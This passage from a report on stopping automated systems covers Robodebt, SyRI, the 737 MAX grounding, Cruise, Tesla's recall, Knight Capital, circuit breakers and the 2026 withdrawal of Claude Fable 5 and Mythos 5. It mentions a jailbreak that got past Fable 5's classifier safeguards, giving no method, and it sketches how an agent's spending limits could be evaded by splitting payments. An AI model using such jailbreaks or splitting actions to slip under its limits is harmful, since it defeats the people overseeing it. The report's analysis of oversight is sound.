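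Even a reviewer who avoids these problems and spots a faulty rule can usually overturn only the case in front of her. A Cigna doctor who thinks a diagnosis is missing from the list can approve the claim, but the next batch will contain the same mismatch. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. A claims reviewer without that power puts her name to decisions made by a system she can't control. Green argues that this suits the agency and the software's vendor, who can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. He would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that justification to public review before adoption.

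### The objection arithmetic

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions and gets 20% of them wrong, which is 200,000 errors. If 2% of the people wrongly affected object, there are 4,000 objections. If 80% of those succeed, the institution corrects 3,200 decisions, or 1.6% of the errors. Most objectors win, but the other 196,800 errors stand. The rule is unchanged, so the next million decisions will contain another 200,000 errors.

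Even if ten times as many people objected, the institution would need to hear 40,000 cases, and 168,000 errors would still stand. Objecting also takes time, documents and some confidence that the institution could be mistaken. Carney describes people who had done nothing wrong but paid because they assumed that Centrelink must know what it was doing.

Robodebt's actual figures are worse than the invented ones. About 433,000 people had unlawful debts, and the tribunal made 431 decisions questioning averaging, or roughly one decision for every thousand people. The comparison is loose because internal reviews removed some debts before they reached the tribunal and the tribunal's count runs to 2022.

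Objections are also poor evidence of how bad a system is. In the invented example, the institution can truthfully say that it has reversed only 0.32% of its decisions. An outsider who knows that 80% of objections succeed might suspect that the error rate is much higher, but can't tell how much higher. A better system that got only 1% of its decisions wrong would produce the same 4,000 objections and 3,200 reversals if 40% of the people affected by its errors objected. The appeals figures would be identical, even though the first system made 190,000 more errors.

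A random audit can tell them apart. If someone draws 200 of the million decisions at random, checks them properly and finds 40 wrong, the estimated error rate is 20%. The standard error is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 200, or about 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% margin is just under 6 points either way. Even at the bottom of that range, about 14%, some 140,000 decisions would be wrong. The margin hardly depends on the total number of decisions, so 200 files would do nearly as well for ten million. Checking 200 files takes a twentieth of the work of hearing 4,000 objections.

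Audits also have limits. Someone has to know the right answer, which for Robodebt meant finding the same old payslips. A small sample can easily miss an error that affects few people. If a fault affects one decision in a thousand, an audit of 200 decisions has about an 82% chance of finding no case of it. An audit could well miss the lender's error about a single small town in the earlier example, and complaints from that town might reveal it sooner. Somebody must also have a reason to act on the number an audit produces. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias.

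### What appeals achieve, and a challenge to a whole system

Individual appeals are still useful. A person who wins gets her money back, which halting the system wouldn't by itself achieve. Appeals can also expose a pattern, as Robodebt's eventually did. Carney began criticising the scheme publicly after his position on the tribunal ended in September 2017 and the tribunal did not renew it. (Holmes found too little evidence to infer that the non-renewal was meant to prevent scrutiny.) In 2018 a tribunal member relied on one of Carney's articles in ruling averaging unlawful. The ruling and the article prompted the social services department to consult an outside law firm, which advised in a draft that August that the law did not permit averaging. But the department never had the advice finalised, and the scheme ran for another 15 months. People inside the department could see the pattern by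 then, but they either couldn't stop the scheme or chose not to.

Australia has since replaced the tribunal, partly to make such a pattern harder to hide. According to Kyrou, the new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that show up in its cases. It can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and other members must consider the rulings of a new senior panel when similar issues arise. Kyrou believes these changes would have brought Robodebt to a head by March 2017, though he admits the department might still have avoided a ruling by the panel. None of the changes he describes lets the tribunal suspend a scheme while it decides a case, so notices could still have gone out at 20,000 a week.

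A Dutch case challenged an entire system more directly. The government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined personal records from several public bodies and flagged people for officials to investigate for possible benefit or tax fraud. Those people were not automatically told, so individual objections were nearly impossible. Civil-liberties groups, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, sued the state over the legislation behind SyRI, and the country's largest trade union joined them.

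On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but found that SyRI was too opaque for outsiders to verify how it assessed risk and that its safeguards were too weak for such an intrusion. It declared that the legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

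The organisations didn't have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anybody, and the court didn't have to work out how often it did. The Dutch government also had no debt it could set to zero to end the case, as the Australian government had tried to do with Masterton and Amato. But the ruling left the Dutch state free to try again with a better law, and it depended on organisations with the money and the legal right to sue over a system whose workings they could not see.

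## Grounding a whole fleet: the Boeing 737 MAX and Cruise's robotaxis

Each tribunal ruling against Robodebt changed one person's debt, but an aviation regulator can ground every aircraft of the same design. If the design may have caused one crash, all the aircraft that share it are suspect. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and California did something similar to Cruise's robotaxis in October 2023. In both cases, regulators could act without first finding that any other aircraft or car was faulty.

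### The software that pushed the nose down

Business Jet Traveler explains that the 737 MAX has larger and heavier engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it behaves close to a stall. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. American rules require the force needed to pull the control column to increase with the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When that angle is very high, MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder to hold the aircraft where it is. MCAS should never activate in normal flight.

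The original version of MCAS could act on a single sensor. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down during normal flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, identifies this as the unsafe condition in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). It adds that the fault, combined with other effects in the cockpit, could leave the crew unable to fly and land safely.

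Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that described how a faulty sensor could force the aircraft into a dive. It required airlines to revise the flight manual to give pilots a procedure for countering unwanted stabiliser movement. The software stayed the same and the 737 MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

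### The groundings of March 2019

China grounded the aircraft on 11 March. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, suspended flights from 19:00 UTC the next day. EASA's *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019) covered "all serial numbers" of both MAX models, although investigators had not yet established the causes of the crashes. European rules forbid flying an aircraft in breach of such a directive, as EASA notes, so the agency didn't need each airline's agreement. Regulators in dozens of countries grounded the MAX while the FAA was still reaffirming its safety, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

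President Trump announced the American grounding on the afternoon of 13 March, as Reints (2019) reported in *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*. The legal power belonged to the head of the FAA, who can issue orders with immediate effect after determining that there is an air-safety emergency. Daniel Elwell, the acting administrator, signed the order, published as *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). It barred American airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in United States territory.

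The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported from a flight-tracking map that about three dozen of the aircraft were in the air when the grounding was announced. The order let them continue to their next planned landing but not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers, for example to take an aircraft to storage or test a repair. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its operating certificate, and a pilot risked a fine of up to $1,466 per flight or the loss of their licence. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

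The FAA's order, which doesn't mention MCAS, relied on new information from the Ethiopian wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off, and on refined satellite tracking of its path. These showed "some similarities" with the Lion Air crash, which warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". That possibility was enough for the FAA to ground the fleet after two crashes.

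### Did the FAA wait too long?

The FAA can defend the three days it took to ground the MAX after the Ethiopian accident by saying that it was waiting for physical evidence and that no other MAX crashed in that time. The lack of another crash is weak support, because even a very dangerous aircraft would probably have got through three days. One more MAX had crashed in the 132 days after Lion Air's, and at that rate the chance of another crash in any three-day period is only about 2%, though this is a crude estimate from a single event.

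Regulators elsewhere grounded the MAX without waiting for the evidence the FAA cited. Two aircraft of a new type had crashed within minutes of take-off, less than five months apart, and the FAA had known since November of a fault that could cause such a crash. An earlier order based on a mistaken suspicion would have led to some cancelled flights, which seems a small harm. But a regulator that grounded aircraft on every suspicion would soon find it harder to persuade anyone that an emergency was real.

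The longer delay, between the two crashes, was the deadly one. In November 2018 the FAA knew how a bad sensor could force the aircraft down, and judged that a procedure for pilots would be enough. Its 2020 directive replaced that measure with new software, rewiring, new procedures and tests. A grounding in November would have rested on one accident whose investigation had barely begun, so the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. But the FAA already had a plausible mechanism, and 157 people died because it waited for a second crash to confirm it.

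The other regulators could each act without the FAA's permission, even though the FAA had approved the original design. This limited the damage a slow decision by the FAA could do. It also meant the worldwide halt consisted of many national ones, each with its own legal basis.

### Twenty months to return

After issuing an emergency order, the FAA must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. In August 2020 it proposed a set of corrections and invited comments. It received about 230, including some from airlines, pilots' unions, foreign regulators and the families of people killed on the Ethiopian flight. In September the FAA and the regulators of Brazil, Canada and the European Union tried the new cockpit procedures with airline pilots of varied experience. A separate board reviewed the redesigned MCAS. The board included specialists from NASA and the Air Force, and FAA staff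 who had taken no part in the original approval.

The FAA required these changes, among others:

- MCAS now needs readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew.
- MCAS can activate only once each time the sensors detect a high angle, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilot loses control of the aircraft's pitch using the column alone.
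- Operators had to separate certain wires, test the sensor system and make a test flight with each aircraft before returning it to service.

The regulators also concluded that airline pilots needed special training, including time in a full flight simulator.

Some commenters, including the Ethiopian victims' families, objected to the basic design. Some wanted MCAS removed, and others wanted enough redundancy to keep it working after a failure. The FAA answered that a system must survive a single failure only if the aircraft can't fly and land safely without it. Pilots can fly the MAX without MCAS, so it is acceptable for most failures to switch it off. Off is therefore a safe state for MCAS, as it would be for the hospital's purchasing agent as long as staff could still order by telephone.

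On 18 November 2020 the FAA began lifting the grounding in stages, as set out in its notice *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes*. The ban ended at once for newly certified aircraft built to the corrected design. It also ended for foreign-registered aircraft, though the FAA said it would restrict their access if their home regulators didn't require the new design or something at least as safe. For the existing American fleet, the directive replaced the ban two days later and required each aircraft to be corrected before it flew again. The fleet that one order had grounded therefore returned to service one aircraft at a time, as owners completed the work.

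### A robotaxi that moved after it had stopped

Cruise, a company about 90% owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, and drove away. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023). The department (DMV) issues the state's permits for driverless cars.

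Cruise later published an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The safe state in this case was to stay where it was, although getting out of traffic is often the safer way to end a journey.

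Cruise and the DMV disagree about what happened when they met the next day. The DMV says that the video it saw ended at the first stop, that Cruise didn't mention the later movement, and that it learned of the movement from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, concluded from 88 interviews and more than 200,000 documents that staff had played or tried to play the full video when briefing officials. In three of the meetings, connection problems probably prevented officials from seeing it properly. The firm found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. But more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings, and those giving the briefings relied on the video to show it instead of describing it themselves.

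Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, is harder to excuse. Companies must report such crashes, and Cruise's report of 3 October left out the dragging. The company gave NHTSA a full copy of the video that day but didn't correct the omission in a later report. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, the company accepted responsibility in November 2024 for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding about intent.

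### Withdrawing the permits

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing on 24 October, 22 days after the collision and 11 days after it obtained the full video. Its main reasons were that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In its order, the DMV generalised from one car to the whole fleet, saying the manoeuvre indicated that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian was involved.

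Cruise could request a hearing within five days, and the DMV then had up to 21 days to hold it, but the cars had to stay off the road in the meantime. Police could impound any car that Cruise operated despite the order. KQED reported that Cruise learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning and said it would stop all driverless operations in the city.

The halt was fairly narrow. It did not apply to Waymo, the other driverless taxi company in San Francisco. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) specifies that Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The DMV also had no power over Cruise's cars in other states, but Cruise paused all its driving nationwide, including supervised testing.

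San Francisco's government had worried about driverless taxis before the collision but couldn't suspend a permit. The California Public Utilities Commission and the DMV share authority over these services. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements before allowing them to expand, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The commission authorised Cruise and Waymo to operate driverless cars in the city in August 2023.

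On 7 November Cruise filed a recall covering 950 copies of the faulty collision software. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) records that Cruise had already updated its supervised test cars over the air and would repair the driverless cars before they returned to service. The technical fix had taken about five weeks. But a software update couldn't by itself resolve the DMV's complaint about candour. The suspension had no end date, and to have it lifted Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies. Its chief executive left, as did nine people in December alone, including leaders from its legal, government affairs and safety teams.

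For more than a year after the pause, GM's executives kept promising that the robotaxis would return, according to *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024). GM stopped funding them in December 2024, citing an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand (GM, 2024). Those reasons may be sincere, but the long absence can't have helped Cruise compete. A company can lose its business to a formally temporary suspension, which is a good reason to require prompt hearings and clear conditions for restarting.

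### Two million Teslas that stayed on the road

A recall doesn't always take a product out of service. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because of a defect in Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) estimated that all of them had the defect. According to NHTSA, Tesla had said the system's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

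Tesla dealt with this by sending the cars a software update, which avoided the garage visit that a physical recall usually requires. Autopilot remained available. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as remedied, or nearly 99% of the fleet.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had fixed the problem. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that the agency had found at least 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. When it tested cars with the camera obscured, it could not identify any change in when the driver warnings began. Auto Dealer Today's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024) reported that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. The crashes alone prove little, since some would be likely among two million cars even after a good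 repair. The unchanged warnings are more troubling, though they concern only one test condition.

Tesla could presumably have used the same channel to disable automatic steering until it had a tested remedy. Drivers who supervised the system properly would then have lost it because others didn't, which is a real drawback. But the high completion rate measures only how many cars received the update, not whether it made drivers pay attention.

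| | 737 MAX in the United States | Cruise in California | Tesla's Autopilot recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Means | Aircraft land and may not take off again | Company withdraws its driverless cars | Software update; Autopilot keeps running |
| Authority | FAA orders; a court can review | DMV suspends; a hearing can follow | Tesla files the recall; NHTSA can investigate the remedy |
| Trigger | Similarities between two crashes | One collision and incomplete disclosure | Controls that may not prevent misuse |
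| Standing | Crash investigators supply the evidence; the public comments on the corrections | Another agency alerts the DMV; the city can object but not suspend | NHTSA can question the remedy using crash reports and its own tests |
| Restart conditions | Approved design, repairs and a test flight for each aircraft | Proof to the DMV that Cruise has corrected the deficiencies | None, since nothing stopped |

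### What a general-purpose model lacks

The 737 MAXs were easy to find because each had a serial number and a known operator, and so were Cruise's robotaxis, because Cruise ran the fleet itself. A developer of a general-purpose AI model can identify its direct customers, but it may not know every product they have built on the model, let alone who holds a copy of published weights. A regulator that ordered a halt might therefore be unable to tell how much of the system was still running.

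Airlines and robotaxi companies also need permission to operate. When the regulator withdraws it, the company has to stop before contesting the decision, and it usually obeys because the licence is worth more than a few weeks of service. American law requires no such permission for a general-purpose model. Perez points out that Congress has created no federal regime for stopping AI systems, and that an executive order of June 2026 expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Some deployers, such as banks and hospitals, hold licences for other reasons. Their regulators might be able to stop them from using a model, but the model would keep running for everyone else.

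Reporting is less of a gap, at least on paper, because some state AI laws require reporting or disclosure, though Perez notes that they don't give anyone the power to interrupt a system. The Cruise case shows the risk of relying on such requirements alone, since the company filed its report on time but left out the most important fact. Regulators need their own access to the evidence, as crash investigators had to the Ethiopian wreckage.

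A defined process for returning to service may be the hardest feature to copy. The FAA could specify a correction as precisely as a 5.5-degree difference between two sensors, then check each aircraft against an approved design. A developer can test whether a model still produces a particular failure, but retraining may change its behaviour elsewhere, and people use it for tasks that no one has listed. The regulator would have to decide which tests were enough while every customer waited, including those whose use was unrelated to the fault.

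That breadth would also make a regulator slower to order a halt. The FAA took three days and the DMV took 22, even though far fewer people depended on the systems they stopped. Such delays are sometimes tolerable when accidents are rare, but a halt that comes days later is useless against a program that does its damage in minutes, which is why stock exchanges use automatic halts.

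## Halts that fire automatically: Knight Capital and the stock exchanges

In 2012 Knight Capital, a broker based in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. On 1 August that year its software malfunctioned and sent unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight's staff spent those minutes looking for the fault while the software kept trading.

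The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated Knight. Most of what follows comes from the order that settled the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

### The old code on the eighth server

Knight's automated router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

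In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician mistakenly copied it to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the technician's work.

When flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, they switched on the old function, which no longer stopped trading once an order was filled. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

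From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to an order. But the account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

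Then Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse because the earlier version contained the fault, so orders on those servers began to activate Power Peg too.

By the time the router stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and was short about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back. Other investors were also affected, as the price of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. According to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), Knight's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Knight later merged with Getco, one of the firms that had helped to rescue it.

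### What a thirty-minute approval would have cost

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. Suppose an engineer had understood the problem the moment the market opened, but needed permission to disconnect the router, and approval took 30 minutes. At the average rate, the wait would have cost about $307 million. The actual losses didn't build up evenly, because the attempted fix made the problem worse partway through, but any plausible figure is far too much to lose while waiting for approval.

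Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades accumulated, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. The router built up $6.65 billion in positions, about $148 million a minute. At that rate, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Perhaps $2 million was too low for everyday use, but even a limit a hundred times higher would have been reached in under a minute and a half.

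Knight's engineers could have built these controls. One of the firm's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies if their losses grew too large. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have revealed the fault almost at once. Knight also hadn't told its technology staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they had to work that out during the emergency.

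### A rule that Knight was already breaking

Almost two years before the failure, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) described a very similar hypothetical case, in which a faulty program places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million. At the time, some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks.

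The SEC responded with the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). It requires a broker to have controls that reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if it appears to be an error or a duplicate. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but not the financial limits, so a customer can't loosen its own limit to trade more.

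Brokers had to comply with most of the rule from July 2011 and with the rest from that November. According to the SEC, Knight was in breach from the start, although its own compliance staff had concluded that it complied. They had listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that those worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill. It fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the yearly certificate required by the rule, but a drafting error limited it to stating that Knight had "processes" for complying.

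The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what the failure cost, so it can't have given brokers much more reason to be careful. The larger weakness was that nobody outside Knight had tested the controls before they were needed. A drill that sent runaway orders through a copy of the router would have shown within seconds that nothing stopped them.

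### Stopping the whole market

The market access rule makes each broker stop its own bad orders, while a market-wide circuit breaker stops everyone's trading when prices fall too far. A circuit breaker probably wouldn't have caught Knight, which was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts, so the market as a whole had no reason to plunge. American exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988 to handle panics, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day the previous October.

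The current triggers depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. The SEC's guide for investors, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, gives these thresholds:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

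The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. A separate circuit breaker pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds.

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges, trading firms and the brokers' self-regulatory body, explains how a halt works. Before the market opens, a shared data system calculates the three index levels that would trigger a halt. From 9:30 it receives a new index value every second. If the index falls to one of those levels, the system sends a message and the exchanges halt trading in all listed shares, more than 9,000 in total. After 15 minutes, the exchanges begin auctions that match the waiting orders and reopen each share. Nobody has to judge whether the fall is a panic, because the exchanges and the SEC settled what would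 count as an emergency, and how trading would resume, when they wrote and approved the rules.

The breaker fired four times in eight trading days in March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread.

| Date | Trading halted at | Lowest point that day | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

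On each day, all the shares in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The slowest part of the system was the halt in index futures, which depended on people. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where those futures trade, didn't receive the automatic message, so its staff listened in on a conference call and halted trading by hand. They were about a minute late each time, and investors traded roughly 4,400 contracts in the gaps.

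These thresholds took decades to arrive at. The first were fixed numbers of points on the Dow, so they represented smaller percentage falls as the index rose. In October 1997 the breaker halted trading after a drop of about 4.5%, then closed the market early at about 7%. Regulators decided this was too sensitive and raised the first threshold to 10%. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% within minutes and rebounded without setting off the breaker, so the exchanges lowered the first threshold to 7%.

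### Do circuit breakers calm a panic or hurry it?

An investor who needs cash today might be willing to wait out a 6% fall. If another 1% would halt trading, she may sell immediately for fear of being unable to sell later. When enough people do the same, their selling pushes the market down to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker, and the model produced this effect. They then examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, by Vereckey, reports that as the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate and further falls became more likely. This fits the model, but steep falls tend to be volatile anyway, so it is hard to be sure how much the breaker contributed.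 In the model, a halt can leave investors better or worse off, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

The worst example is China's circuit breaker, introduced in January 2016 with a 5% threshold. It fired on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to reflect new information.

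The studies of the March 2020 halts are more favourable. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen hardest and helped steady the market overall. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, published by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders held back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect.

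The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that prices kept falling after the 7% halts and then settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. That isn't very convincing, because a further fall after trading resumed can't show whether fear of a halt sped up the first 7% drop. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so there was little trading before them to study.

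On this evidence, a breaker set well outside the market's normal movements probably does little damage and may help, while a tight one can make a panic worse. Some researchers would change the trigger. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes one based on volatility, which weakens the magnet effect in its model. Chen told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly. He saw no obvious signs of disorder in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. But disorder is harder to define in advance than a 7% fall, and a halt is no longer automatic if someone has to recognise disorder on the day.

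### Automatic triggers for AI

An AI agent whose actions can be counted could have the kind of limit that Knight lacked. The hospital's payment software could refuse any payment by the purchasing agent that would take the day's total above a set amount, or any order that doesn't match a request from a ward. The hospital would not let the agent control those limits, just as a broker must not let its customers control the broker's limits. A false alarm would usually only delay some supplies. OpenAI plans an automatic shutdown for its agents.

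Such a limit has to apply before the agent acts, because the hospital cannot take back emails its agent has sent. After the halts of March 2020, by contrast, exchanges were able to cancel about 5,000 options trades that had gone through too late.

Choosing a trigger for a general-purpose model as a whole is much harder. Exchanges can use the S&P 500, a single number, updated every second, that everyone accepts as a measure of how far the market has fallen. There is no such number for the harm a model does. A model can give slightly wrong medical advice to thousands of people while its traffic and revenue look normal. A developer could count the requests its safety filters flag, but that count would also jump if the developer made the filters stricter. The exchanges have also had more than thirty years to adjust their thresholds, and several misfires to learn from.

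A halt message also needs recipients who have agreed to obey it. American shares trade on many exchanges, all of which follow the same rules and receive the same message. Developers could write a similar obligation into their contracts with cloud companies, but people running copied weights have no such contract.

Restarting after a fixed time doesn't transfer well to AI agents either. A 15-minute halt gives investors time to take in the news, and the auction then finds a price at which they are willing to trade. Knight's router would have been just as faulty after 15 minutes, and so would a malfunctioning agent. Perez's proposal that emergency orders should expire makes sense as a protection against officials who might abuse them, but when a limit has stopped a faulty agent, the agent should stay stopped until someone has found the fault.

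Anyone who knows the threshold can also stay just below it. A thief who took over the hospital's agent could split one large payment into many small ones, or spread them over several accounts. The market access rule addresses part of this problem by requiring limits on each customer's total as well as on single orders. The hospital could likewise limit its total payments, but an attacker who used the same model through fifty companies could stay under every company's limit.

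## A government order takes two models offline: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, an order from the United States government led to the worldwide withdrawal of two AI models, with no automatic trigger involved. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Officials acted on 12 June, a day after another company told them of a weakness in Fable 5. The model went offline that evening, along with a restricted version called Claude Mythos 5, and stayed offline for about 18 days.

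Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is useful to both defenders and attackers of computer systems. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each request. According to Perez, they diverted requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The case for releasing Fable 5 to everyone else therefore depended on its safeguards working.

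### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards), and Amazon told Anthropic. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

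Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 1 p.m. Washington time, according to a source at Anthropic, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It cited a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic left the models up. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first insisted there was no real issue. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the matter.

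The written order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The requirement applied "until further notice" and carried criminal and civil penalties, and Lutnick didn't explain in the letter why it was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

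The order restricted access by nationality, so American users could have kept both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The result was the complete takedown that officials had demanded by telephone that afternoon.

### Offline in three and a half hours

Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's public status notice, gives the start of the suspension as 12:50 a.m. on 13 June. FreeAcademy's *Claude Fable 5 Suspended* specifies that this is UTC, or 8:50 p.m. on 12 June in Washington, three and a half hours after the letter arrived. Axios reports that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

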